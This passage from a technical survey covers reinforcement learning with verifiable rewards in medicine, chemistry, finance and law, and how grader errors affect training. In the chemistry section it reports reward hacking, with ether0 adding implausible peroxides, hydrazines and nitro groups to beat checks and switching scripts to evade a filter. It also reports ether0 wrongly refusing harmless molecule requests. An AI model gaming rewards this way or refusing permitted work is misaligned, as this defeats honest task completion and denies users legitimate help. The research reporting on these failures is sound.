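| Separate training, best checkpoint | 0.329 | 0.248 | 63% | 4.4 |
| Separate training, final checkpoint | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

The outcome and credit rows are averages of three runs, and the other rows come from single runs. A case counts as solved if at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the best strategy's reward.

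Training on the outcome reward raised the average score, but the policy learned to ask fewer questions and did worse on emergencies. In one simulated emergency, the best strategy checks four findings and starts emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. The policy most often asked one question and admitted the patient, for 0.17. The best strategy earns the highest reward by asking more, so the reward was not at fault, but asking less was an easier improvement to find during training.

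Giving credit for informative questions improved results, most clearly on the 35 moderate cases. The test set contained only two emergencies, so it provides very little evidence about them. Murphy and Saenz used the test cases to choose the third method's best checkpoint, which inflates its results.

The credit must be tuned carefully. In a second task, choosing a dose of blood thinner, a useful question reduced entropy by about 0.33. A multiplier of 0.1 therefore gave a credit of 0.033, just above the penalty for asking, and the policy asked 2.7 questions on average, close to the ideal 2.8. With a multiplier of 0.03, the credit was smaller than the penalty, and the policy asked 1.2. With 0.2, it asked 4.1, including many that were not useful enough to justify the penalty. Even with the 0.1 multiplier, the policy's average reward was slightly lower than the untrained model's (−0.036 against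 −0.022), because extra information rarely improved the dosing decision by much.

Denser rewards also failed to preserve good behavior that the policy had already learned. In a third task, deciding whether to renew a prescription, supervised fine-tuning produced a careful policy that asked 2.8 questions on average and scored 0.195 on high-risk cases. Reinforcement learning with the outcome reward raised the overall average score from 0.318 to 0.431, but cut the number of questions to 1.3 and the high-risk score to 0.032. When the reward also gave credit for informative questions, the high-risk score still fell to 0.043. Only seven of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so large drops in their scores barely affected the overall average.

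Reinforcement learning also did not reliably fill gaps in the supervised data. When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk example from the pain task's supervised data, the policy never chose emergency treatment, so a reward could not reinforce that choice. When they kept 30% of those examples, the policy chose emergency treatment in 21% of its attempts, but further training did not reliably correct how it handled emergencies.

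## Training in chemistry, economics and law

Training on medical questions mostly depended on stored answers. In chemistry, software can often check an answer without a stored one, for example by counting a molecule's atoms. Many calculations in finance have one right answer, but explanations and policy judgments are much harder to check. In law, a court's decision can serve as a reference, but an answer that matches it may still rest on a bad argument.

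### Answers that chemistry software can test

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model from the research organisation FutureHouse. The researchers trained it with GRPO on 640,730 problems whose answers are molecules or reactions. The model writes these in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. The same molecule can be written in several ways (ethanol is both CCO and OCC), so the software converts answers to a standard form before comparing them.

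| Task | Stored answer | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the product of a reaction | One molecule | Exact match in standard form |
| Identify a compound found in an organism from its formula | One molecule | Similarity of at least 0.7 |
| Propose a molecule with a given formula or chemical groups | None needed | Atoms, groups and plausibility |
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | None needed | Solubility estimated by a predictive model, plus other constraints |
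| Propose a reaction that makes a target molecule | None needed | Predicted product, and whether the ingredients are on sale |
| Judge scent, toxicity or receptor binding | One option, known from experiments | Exact match |

The second row uses Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number found in either. A molecule that is close but not identical to the correct one can therefore earn the full reward. The last row uses multiple-choice questions because no program can predict these properties accurately enough.

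Some of these tasks are easier to exploit because they have no stored answer. In early experiments, the policy added peroxides to reach a required number of oxygen atoms and hydrazines to make molecules more soluble. These molecules met the stated conditions but were not plausible. Narayanan and colleagues tried handwritten rules, machine-learning models and a standard score for drug-likeness, but the policy found ways around them. They then required every ring, and every atom with its neighbours up to two bonds away, to appear in some known molecule. This check also rejects new ring structures. Even then, the policy used too many nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but undesirable in drugs, so for the last 50 training steps they gave a bonus to correct answers without them.

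The finished ether0 model beat every general and chemistry-specific language model it was compared with on all the open-answer tasks. It reached 70% accuracy in predicting reaction products after training on 46,000 examples. Molecular Transformer, a specialised model, scored 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000 examples, and less than 30% when retrained on ether0's smaller dataset. The comparison somewhat overstates ether0's data efficiency, because its base model had already been trained on a great deal of text.

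On multiple-choice questions, ether0 scored 50.1%, slightly below the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the result was weaker because there were far fewer of these questions, about 16,000, and because each had only one right option, which the policy could memorise. Many of the open tasks accept a range of molecules, so the policy could keep exploring.

The training also removed the base model's ability to hold a conversation. In a later test by other researchers, *MolRGen* (2026), ether0 refused about 11% of requests to generate a molecule and about 40% of requests to predict a property, often because it wrongly treated the substance as potentially harmful.

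### A reward for hitting a target range

Ouyang, Lan and Lin (2026), in *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation*, trained a 4B Qwen3 model to design molecules with a chosen logP. This number measures how strongly a substance prefers an oily solvent to water, which affects how the body absorbs a drug. The target range was −2.5 to −2.0. The reward works as follows:

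1. RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, checks whether the molecule is chemically valid. An invalid molecule gets the minimum reward.
2. RDKit estimates the molecule's logP.
3. If the estimate is in the range, the reward is 1.
4. If it misses by a distance d that is smaller than a set margin δ, the reward is e^(−d/δ). Beyond the margin, the reward is 0.
5. GRPO compares the rewards of 16 molecules written for the same prompt.

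Suppose δ is 0.5 and a smaller group contains four molecules, with logP values of −2.3, −1.8, −1.6 and −0.5. Their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.45 and 0, which give advantages of +1.29, +0.39, −0.22 and −1.46. Training reinforces the second molecule even though its logP is outside the range, because it is closer than most of the others.

This partial credit matters most at the start. After supervised fine-tuning, only 0.46% of the model's molecules were in the range. At that rate, about 93% of groups of 16 would contain no molecule in the range, so a pass-or-fail reward would give the policy no learning signal from those groups. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 46.91%.

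Ouyang and colleagues write that this surpasses all earlier methods, but their table lists an older system, GCPN, at 85.5%. GCPN's molecules were much less varied, though, with a diversity score of 0.392 compared with 0.893 for the new model.

For other goals they changed the formula. To improve a known compound, the reward combines the property score with the squared similarity to that compound:

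reward = λ × similarity² + (1 − λ) × property score

Here the stored molecule is a starting point rather than the right answer, and λ sets how closely the policy should stay to it. One of the properties was penalised logP, which adjusts logP for molecules that are hard to make or contain large rings. When the new molecule needed a similarity of at least 0.4 to the original, the average improvement was 17.50, compared with 12.35 for MOLGEN, the best earlier method. At 0.6, MOLGEN did better, with an average improvement of 12.08 compared with 10.60.

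A policy can raise penalised logP by adding long carbon chains. Ouyang and colleagues take the logarithm of the score to weaken this incentive, but a longer chain still never lowers the reward. A program can measure such a property exactly as defined and still reward molecules that no chemist would want.

### Where chemistry needs a reference or a grader

When the task is to produce a particular molecule, the model's output can be graded against a reference without using a language model. *Logos* (2026) rewards exact matches with a reference molecule and gives partial credit for structural similarity. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader version of this approach, which uses overlap scores for sets of sites, error margins for numbers, and chemical equivalence or similarity for molecules.

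Questions about why a reaction favours one product need a grader, because a correct explanation can take many forms. Numerical answers can need one too. When Ma and colleagues' question asked about two partial pressures, the model being trained answered in a full sentence.

Rewards for correct molecules don't ensure good explanations. As ether0's training progressed, its reasoning began to include invented chemical names and words from other languages. Narayanan and colleagues used a language model to filter out the worst examples before the final round of training. When the filter removed Arabic characters, ether0 started using Cyrillic ones, so they added a rule to remove other scripts too. The filtering also raised test accuracy by a few percentage points. Chemists who reviewed the final model's reasoning found it generally coherent.

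### Numbers and advice in finance

Financial calculations usually have one answer, but a rule-based checker can still reject it. In one example from *Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a model answered 13.12% when the reference was 13.1%. In another, the model wrote "46.18 billion" when the reference was 46184055450.1.

To avoid such errors, training used a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, as the grader. The policy receives a reward of 1 for matching the reference and another 1 for using the required format.

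The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions from a set of about 60,000 examples and was then trained with GRPO. The first stage included open-ended questions, but GRPO used only questions with a definite answer. The table shows the results of each stage alone and of both together.

| Benchmark | Before training | Reinforcement learning only | Imitation only | Both |
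|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 60.0 | 62.1 | 73.0 | 76.0 |
| ConvFinQA | 66.0 | 76.3 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Ant_Finance | 85.0 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 81.0 |
| TFNS | 68.0 | 70.9 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| Finance-Instruct-500K | 49.0 | 57.6 | 61.4 | 62.9 |
| Average | 65.6 | 67.8 | 71.9 | 75.2 |

Scores improved most on FinQA and ConvFinQA, which test calculations based on financial reports. In TFNS, the model classifies financial tweets as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. Imitation produced about two-thirds of the average gain. Reinforcement learning added 3.3 points after imitation, compared with 2.2 without it. It had similarly helped medical models more once they had learned to reason at length.

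Each training stage alone lowered the model's score on Ant_Finance, and the finished model still scored 4 points below the base model. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe its performance outside FinQA and ConvFinQA as comparable to or better than the base model's.

They also report that reinforcement learning alone often produced incoherent text. When asked to calculate the ratio of a company's share price to its earnings per share, the model wrote a string of financial terms mixed with "apple banana" and concluded that the ratio was 4 instead of 10. They blame a reward based only on final answers. But this answer would have earned no accuracy reward, so the example shows that training failed to prevent nonsense, not that the grader rewarded it.

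Advice is harder to grade. In one sample question, a client with 500,000 yuan is choosing between a bank deposit and a government bond. The model had to give the returns, the effects of tax and lower interest rates, and a recommendation. The reference answer is only to choose the government bond. The model's response worked through each part, but a response that recommended the bond with the wrong returns and no mention of tax would have matched the reference just as well.

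Other developers have also preferred questions that are easy to mark. *DianJin-R1* (2025) used exact matching on multiple-choice finance questions for its reinforcement learning and left open-ended questions for future work.

In economics, *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) reports that a 7B model gained 14.7 percentage points on economic reasoning problems after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The model also found the equilibrium of unfamiliar strategic games more often. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own, so a program can check it. Whether a central bank should cut interest rates is harder to check, because the answer depends on uncertain forecasts and on how much inflation one would accept to reduce unemployment. Economists who agree on the facts may therefore still disagree.

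Some financial projects avoid reference answers altogether:

- *Alpha-R1* (2025) has a model select from a set of signals used to choose investments, and rewards it with the return of the resulting portfolio. The return is easy to measure, but luck affects it, so a poor choice can earn a high reward.
- *FormaFin* (2026) trains a model to turn financial rules into formulas, such as the conditions that a lender attaches to a loan. The rules state their own limits, so a solver, a program that tests logical and numerical conditions, can check the formula without a reference or a grader.

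### Court outcomes and legal arguments

The record of a criminal case seems useful as a reference because it names the articles of law that the court applied, the charge and the sentence. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *JPO*, however, that a model can predict the correct charge while relying on laws that don't support it.

Suppose a defendant took a wallet and the court convicted him of theft. One response reaches theft after ruling out force, which would have made the crime robbery. Another reaches it from the word "wallet" alone. Both get the same reward, although the second approach would give the wrong answer in a robbery case. Most datasets contain only the facts and the outcome, not the reasoning that connects them. The outcome also may not be the only defensible one, since another judge might have had good reasons to give a different sentence.

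Kang and colleagues trained models to predict Chinese criminal judgments with a reward that covers both the outcome and the reasoning. For the articles of law, the outcome part is

reward = (correct articles ÷ articles cited) × (correct articles ÷ articles the court applied)

If the court applied two articles and the response cites those two and a third, it earns 2/3 × 1, or 0.67. The charge has the same formula. For the sentence, the reward falls with the relative error:

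reward = e^(−ξ × |predicted sentence − actual sentence| ÷ actual sentence)

where ξ sets how strict the comparison is. With ξ at 1, predicting 27 months when the court gave 36 earns 0.78.

The policy is also rewarded for writing out all four reasoning steps, from the facts to the sentence, and for making the steps fit together. The fit is judged using statistics from earlier cases on how likely each cited article is given the facts, how closely the articles relate to the charge, and how usual the sentence is for that charge.

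These measures reward typical judgments, which are not always right. The sentence measure is highest near the average for the charge, so an unusually light sentence loses credit even if the facts justify it. The article measure averages the probabilities of the cited articles. Because the probabilities of all articles add up to 1, a response that correctly cites two articles can earn at most half of the available credit for this measure.

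Even so, the measures track quality to some extent. In a blind study, three legal experts rated reasoning steps in 800 test cases, and their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.64 to 0.72. Kang and colleagues report that, on three Chinese benchmarks, their method gave better predictions and reasoning than supervised fine-tuning or ordinary reinforcement learning, especially for small models. They acknowledge that the measures can't show why the facts satisfy a law, or why a similar charge does not apply.

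Two other projects add a reward for the reasoning. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) rewards the policy for identifying facts that affect the sentence, such as the amount stolen, the number of offences and the defendant's attitude towards confessing. *LegalEvolver* (2026) trains a model that can search legal sources, and combines a reward for the correct articles, charge and prison term with rubric scores. Leaving out the rubrics lowered its results on predicting outcomes by 1.2 to 1.9 points. These results can't show how much the rubrics improved its arguments.

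Exam questions provide a more definite reference than court cases. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions, mostly from China's judicial exam. Their reward is

reward = 0.9 × correct answer + 0.1 × correct format + 0.1 × legal validity

A language model scores the reasoning 0, 1 or 2 for legal validity, based on whether it applies the law to the facts properly and agrees with the expected answer. A correct answer in the right format receives a reward of 1.0 if its reasoning is worthless and 1.2 if its reasoning is excellent. A wrong answer receives at most 0.3, so the reward favors finding the right option much more than arguing well.

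The model's average over three legal benchmarks rose from 46.7 to 48.0 with supervised fine-tuning alone, 50.1 with reinforcement learning alone and 53.2 with both. The untrained 32B version of the same model scored 57.6. Adding the legal validity reward made training faster and the answers more accurate, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the model's step-by-step legal reasoning.

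*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes to check the law itself with software. A model would translate statutes into formal logic, and a small, reliable program called a proof kernel would determine the reward. The kernel can confirm that a conclusion follows from the formal rules, but it can't settle what a vague word like "reasonable" means or whether a witness told the truth.

### How the three fields compare

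The type of task matters more than the field. The table compares tasks by whether the answer is unique, whether software can check it, and how long a reference would have to be.

| Task | Is the answer unique? | Can software check it? | Reference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry: predict a product | Usually | Yes | One molecule |
| Chemistry: design a molecule | No | Yes, if a program can compute or predict the property | None |
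| Chemistry: explain a result | No | No | A sentence to a paragraph |
| Finance: calculate a figure | Yes, apart from rounding and units | Mostly | One number |
| Economics: recommend a policy | No | No | A long argument, or a rubric |
| Law: answer an exam question | Yes, as set by the examiners | Yes | One or more letters |
| Law: predict a judgment | One recorded outcome, but others may be defensible | Mostly | A few articles, a charge and a sentence |
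| Law: argue a case | No | No | Several pages, or a rubric |

A short reference can make answers easy to grade but still leave out important content. Su and colleagues' grader agreed well with humans on social science answers, but the references were only a few words long. More accurate grading would not help with the bond question, because its reference doesn't address most of what the client asked.

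The evidence is strongest for chemistry, but on ether0's task of making molecules more soluble, the same predictive model provides both the training reward and the test score. If that model is wrong about a type of molecule, both will be too high, and only a laboratory measurement would reveal the error.

The detailed results in economics and finance mostly concern calculations, classifications and exam questions, so they provide little evidence that training improves economic explanations or policy advice. The legal evidence is narrower still, because all four training projects used Chinese law and mainly tested models on exam questions and on predicting court judgments. These benchmarks barely test how well a model can argue for a client, as lawyers must, when the outcome is unknown and the opponent often has a reasonable case.

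## Where reference answers are too ambiguous to grade

In law and economics, the reference answer is often only one of several that an expert would accept. Medical questions can have the same problem, even when the reference is two words long. Suppose a question asks for the diagnosis of a 60-year-old man who has had crushing chest pain for an hour, and the reference is "myocardial infarction" (a heart attack, in which part of the heart muscle dies from lack of blood).

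### How a reference can fail

The table lists six problems that could cost a good answer its reward.

| Problem | In the chest pain question | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent wording | The policy answers "heart attack" | A grader that knows the synonym |
| Different level of detail | The policy answers "acute coronary syndrome", which covers heart attacks and unstable angina | A rule about how specific the answer must be |
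| Several valid answers | The policy lists a heart attack, a torn aorta and a clot in the lung | A question that asks either for one diagnosis or for everything to rule out |
| Missing conditions | The question omits the blood test that tells a heart attack from unstable angina | The test result |
| Out-of-date answer | The reference follows an old definition of a heart attack | A date in the question, or a new reference |
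| Wrong reference | The stored answer is "pulmonary embolism", a clot in the lung | The right answer |

A better grader solves only the problem of wording. The other problems come from the question or the reference, and they can overlap. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. If the question reports a high troponin level, "acute coronary syndrome" is too vague, because it also covers unstable angina, which doesn't cause that damage. Without that result in the question, it is arguably a better answer than the reference.

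The list of three diagnoses is also hard to judge. A doctor who has just met this patient should consider all three, but a policy could also learn to write lists to avoid giving a single answer.

A reference answer can become outdated even if it was correct when written. In 2000, European and American heart specialists redefined heart attacks around troponin tests, which detect smaller injuries than the older tests did. Some patients whose reference answer would once have been "unstable angina" would now be diagnosed with a heart attack.

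Missing conditions are common in engineering too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a question about Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a part to the number of load cycles it survives. The question omits the maximum number of cycles, which is needed to solve it. The reference answer uses 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice.

### How grading errors affect learning

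Let p be the probability that the policy's answer is correct. The grader accepts correct answers at a rate called TPR, the true positive rate, and wrong answers at a rate called FPR, the false positive rate. The expected reward is

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

With a perfect grader, the expected reward is p, the probability of a correct answer. With an imperfect one, GRPO removes the constant FPR when it subtracts the group average, leaving the difference J = TPR − FPR. J is how much more reward a correct answer earns on average than a wrong one. If a grader accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, J is 0.7. When J is 0, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and when J is negative, they favour wrong answers.

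GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes with the share of answers accepted. In a large group, the average gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong answer is

gap = J ÷ √(q × (1 − q)), where q = FPR + J × p

Suppose a quarter of the answers are correct. A perfect grader produces a gap of 2.31. A grader that rejects half of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones produces a gap of 1.51, and one that accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones produces a gap of 1.03. Both imperfect graders have a J of 0.5, but false positives shrink the gap more. If three-quarters of the answers are correct, the last two figures swap, so false positives are worse on hard questions and false negatives are worse on easy ones. An experiment by Rad and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi cite, is consistent with the first case, where false positives are worse. They trained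 a model on coding problems with J fixed at 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

A wrong reference does harm only when the policy sometimes makes the same mistake, in which case it reverses the signal for that question. Suppose the stored answer to the chest pain question is "pulmonary embolism". Of eight responses, five correctly say "heart attack", two say "pulmonary embolism" and one says "panic attack". An accurate grader accepts only the two that match the reference, so they get an advantage of +1.73 and the five correct answers get −0.58. For this question TPR is 0, FPR is two out of three, and J is −0.67. If no response had said "pulmonary embolism", every reward would have been 0 and the policy would have learned nothing from the question.

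Questions with sound references can outweigh those whose rewards are reversed. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, also included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of maths problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even with the rewards reversed for 40% of its training questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. With 50% reversed it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed.

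Zhu and Kang ran a harsher test, in which the wrong references were mistakes the model tended to make. When 10% of the references were wrong in this way, accuracy across five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points, and when all of them were, it fell by 9.8. The larger loss is still surprisingly small for a training set without right answers, but these benchmarks may understate the damage, because some maths models improve on them under almost any reward. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on one of them by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

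### Correcting for the errors

If developers know how often a grader errs, they can adjust the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* derives two such corrections. The backward correction solves the formula above for the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct answers then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1, and wrong answers average 0, as intended. But when J is small, the corrected rewards become extreme, and chance has a large effect on each update. With a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.4, for example, the rewards are 6 and −4.

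The forward correction avoids this division and needs only the false negative rate, FNR = 1 − TPR. An accepted answer gets a weight of FNR and a rejected one gets FNR − 1. If FNR is 0.2, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. Correct answers average 0 and wrong ones average −0.7, so training improves the policy by making wrong answers less likely.

Developers can estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 300 of 1,000 answers and rejects the other 700. The model rechecks 70 of the rejected answers and finds 7 correct, which suggests that about 70 of the 700 were correct. The estimated false negative rate is 70 ÷ (300 + 70), or 19%. This assumes the small model grades the sample correctly.

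Both corrections have to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 with artificial errors that depended on format. With real checkers' errors, the corrections improved on rule-based rewards by only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

The corrections assume that the grader makes errors at the same rate for every question and wording, but an exact-match checker's errors depend on the wording. It accepts "myocardial infarction" every time and rejects "heart attack" every time, so the forward correction gives the first answer +0.2 and the second −0.8, and the policy still learns to prefer the longer term. Wrong references also break the assumption, because they cause errors only on the questions that have them, and the corrections don't identify those questions. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the forward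 correction failed even with the true error rates.

### Error rates by field

In Huang and colleagues' tests, rule-based checkers recognised 35% to 58% of correct answers in general science, compared with an average of 86% to 93% in mathematics. If the checkers accept almost no wrong answers in either field, J is about 0.9 in mathematics and 0.5 or less in much of science. Gupta and Joshi's survey has no comparable figures for law or economics, and for medicine it has only figures for rubrics. Judged against a panel of stronger models, a weak grader had a false positive figure of 10.3% in medicine and 19.8% in science. Its false negatives were rarer, at 6.8% in medicine and 4.4% in science.

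Even in mathematics, the choice of checker strongly affects which correct answers are accepted. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any checker that rejects such a rewrite is definitely wrong, so the test needs no human judges. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were the same software with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. With one of those settings, differences in spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections. Real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the rates don't predict how many answers a checker would reject in training.

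A missing full stop is easy to fix, but the right numerical tolerance may depend on the question. One checker in Xin's audit accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepted any answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000. The same tolerance would be useful for the "46.18 billion" answer in *Fin-R1*, which is within 0.01% of its reference, because rounding is fine for a company's revenue. But if the question asks how many ways a set of objects can be arranged, an answer that is off by one is wrong.

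The language of the answer can also affect grading. In *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026) gave three models the same 80 school maths problems in English, Japanese and Chinese and collected eight answers to each. The table shows how often exact matching rejected correct answers from Qwen3-8B.

| Language | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|
| English | 12.2% |
| Japanese | 64.2% |
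| Chinese | 7.3% |

The model could solve the Japanese problems, but in 307 of the 308 rejected answers it had put the number in angle brackets. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had their worst results in English, where they added other formatting marks. When Zhou and colleagues tested the checker on a fixed list of answer formats, its error rate was about 71% in all three languages. The difference between languages disappeared because the list contained the same formats for each one. Developers therefore need to measure error rates on the answers of the policy they are training, separately for each language. A single correction for all three languages would be too strong for Chinese and too weak for Japanese.

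### Checking the experts' answers

Most of the errors discussed so far were the checker's, but references can also be wrong. To find out how often, researchers have re-examined Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions by experts in many fields. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a paper of the same name. It originally had 3,000 questions, of which 2,500 remain. The instructions to reviewers required each question to be precise and have a single, objectively correct answer, but reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if this would take more than five minutes.

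FutureHouse, the organisation that developed ether0, used its own research software and outside experts to review the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post that quotes the review, reports that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers (± 3.7 percentage points). Ríos (2025) adds in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the review covered 321 questions, and that the evidence supported about half of the answers and left about a fifth open to interpretation.

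One question asks how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The reference answer is one hour. FutureHouse reads the American pharmacy standard as applying that hour to vials and requiring staff to use an ampoule immediately. A policy trained on this question would earn a reward for unsafe advice. Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the reference answer is oganesson. Laboratories have made only five atoms of it, and chemists predict it would be a solid rather than a gas.

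The benchmark's team then checked biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, so part of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how much disagreement counts as an error. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports that 16 of 99 reference answers were wrong or physically impossible.

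The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, and the team compared the answer with eight attempts by each of several strong models. The team's own experts then made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed without changes. Two independent teams proposed repairs to the rest, and 1,143 were revised. The other 689 remained uncertain, for example because experts could not agree or because the answer depended on unusual assumptions.

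These figures include more than wrong references, because the revisions also covered faults in the questions and worked explanations, and the reviewers put questions from fields with weak or subjective standards in the uncertain group. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. This suggests many models had been losing points for correct answers. But models also helped suggest and check the revisions, which may have made some of the new references closer to the answers models tend to give.

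The benchmark's selection method inflates its error rate, so the rate can't be applied to exam answers in general. The benchmark accepted only questions that leading models failed, and questions with wrong references pass this filter easily because correct answers to them are marked wrong. Suppose 5 out of 100 submitted questions have wrong references and models can solve 80% of the other 95. The filter keeps 19 sound questions and all 5 bad ones, so 21% of the final set has wrong references.

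The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. A Chinese news report from October 2026, IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, lists scores of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 37% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The higher score puts a rough limit on the remaining errors, since a strong model's answers agree with about two-thirds of the references. For the other third, we can't tell from this score how many references are wrong and how many questions are just hard.

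### Why long references are harder

Su and colleagues' large grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, agreed with humans on 92.9% of answers, but the references were only about four words long. On paragraph-length answers, the same model agreed with humans only 57.1% of the time. That figure comes from *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026), which tested graders on 1,618 questions with long references, about 300 words on average in the English part. For each question, human annotators picked out the key points of the reference and decided which of two responses covered them better, or whether the two were equally good. The graders then made the same 7,323 comparisons.

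Three people with doctorates agreed with the annotators 79.9% of the time, and the best single model, GPT-5, reached 62.5%. Scores were lower than for short answers partly because the two responses were deliberately close in quality and "tie" was a third option. GPT-4o, the best of the seven models in that comparison, recognised only 9.2% of the ties in English and 14.6% in Chinese. But the test resembles what GRPO requires, a ranking of several answers to the same question.

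The table shows how often two of the graders chose correctly in each subject.

| Subject | Language | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | English | 67.5% | 64.4% |
| Biology | English | 65.7% | 65.1% |
| Geography | Chinese | 65.5% | 62.0% |
| Economics | English | 61.9% | 63.0% |
| Planetary science | English | 61.6% | 64.4% |
| Technology | English | 60.2% | 60.4% |
| Engineering | English | 59.8% | 60.5% |
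| Medicine | Chinese | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Mathematics | English | 57.1% | 58.1% |
| Law | Chinese | 54.9% | 46.1% |
| History | Chinese | 54.3% | 51.8% |
| Physics | English | 52.2% | 55.9% |
| Politics | Chinese | 51.1% | 49.1% |
| Psychology | Chinese | 42.7% | 44.8% |

In Su and colleagues' data, agreement was highest in the humanities, but here history and politics are near the bottom. The length of the reference probably matters more than the subject. The ranking of subjects is uncertain because the Chinese questions came from exams and the English ones from a Reddit forum, and human experts also did worse in Chinese. Judging by the percentages, law, medicine and psychology had only about 100 comparisons each.

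Most of the errors that Fan and colleagues examined in two models came from misidentifying the key points or ignoring false and irrelevant statements. A long reference also omits many valid points. For a question about how police track down a fugitive, the reference, written by a forum user, lists relatives' homes, television news, licence plate scanners and social media. One response suggests tracking dogs, which police use, but a grader that follows the reference strictly would give no credit for them.

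Measures of textual similarity did worse than most of the language models. ROUGE, which counts the words two texts share, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of their words, chose correctly 52.6% and 53.3% of the time. That is only about 5 points better than always choosing the longer response. Without the ties, they reached about 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Two long responses on the same topic share much of their vocabulary whether or not they are right. "Give this patient a clot-dissolving drug" and "Do not give this patient a clot-dissolving drug" differ by two words. Overlap rewards like the one in *Med-U1* are therefore a weak basis for training on long medical answers.

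It is unclear how accurate a grader has to be. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with graders that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The experiment did not use the comparisons in *LFQA-E*, so these thresholds don't apply directly, but none of the graders in *LFQA-E* came close to even 81%.

### Remedies and their costs

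Storing several reference answers, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", solves the problem of wording, but someone with medical knowledge has to write the list. Adding equivalent answers helped VeriFree only slightly in mathematics. A longer answer, such as a page of legal advice, has too many acceptable versions to list.

Developers can use a small language model to recheck the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. In *TinyV*, this added 2.6 to 2.8 points to the policy's score and made each training step 6% slower. Another combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. The second check can recover correct answers, but it also accepts some wrong ones, and it can't fix a wrong reference answer.

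A grader could give partial credit, so that "acute coronary syndrome" earns half the reward when the reference answer is "myocardial infarction". Someone then has to decide how much credit each level of detail should earn, and the right amount depends on what information the question gives. Giving broad answers too much credit would train the policy to answer vaguely.

**Discarding disputed questions.** Gupta and Joshi found that re-checking references was the only remedy that worked when they were wrong. Experts are expensive, and 28% of the questions were still uncertain after the work on *HLE-Verified*. Asking several models to vote is cheaper, but they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study from the survey, nine leading models provided only about as much independent evidence as two independent models would. Discarding every disputed question also removes those that call for judgement,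 which were the reason to look beyond mathematics.

A rubric can reward a treatment plan for mentioning aspirin and checking for bleeding risk without prescribing the rest. But the criteria can be ambiguous too. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, 18 graders had balanced accuracies of 56% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. Rubrics also benefit from a good reference. A policy trained with rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, while a policy whose rubrics drew on reference answers scored 35.9.

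### Questions to keep away from a single reference

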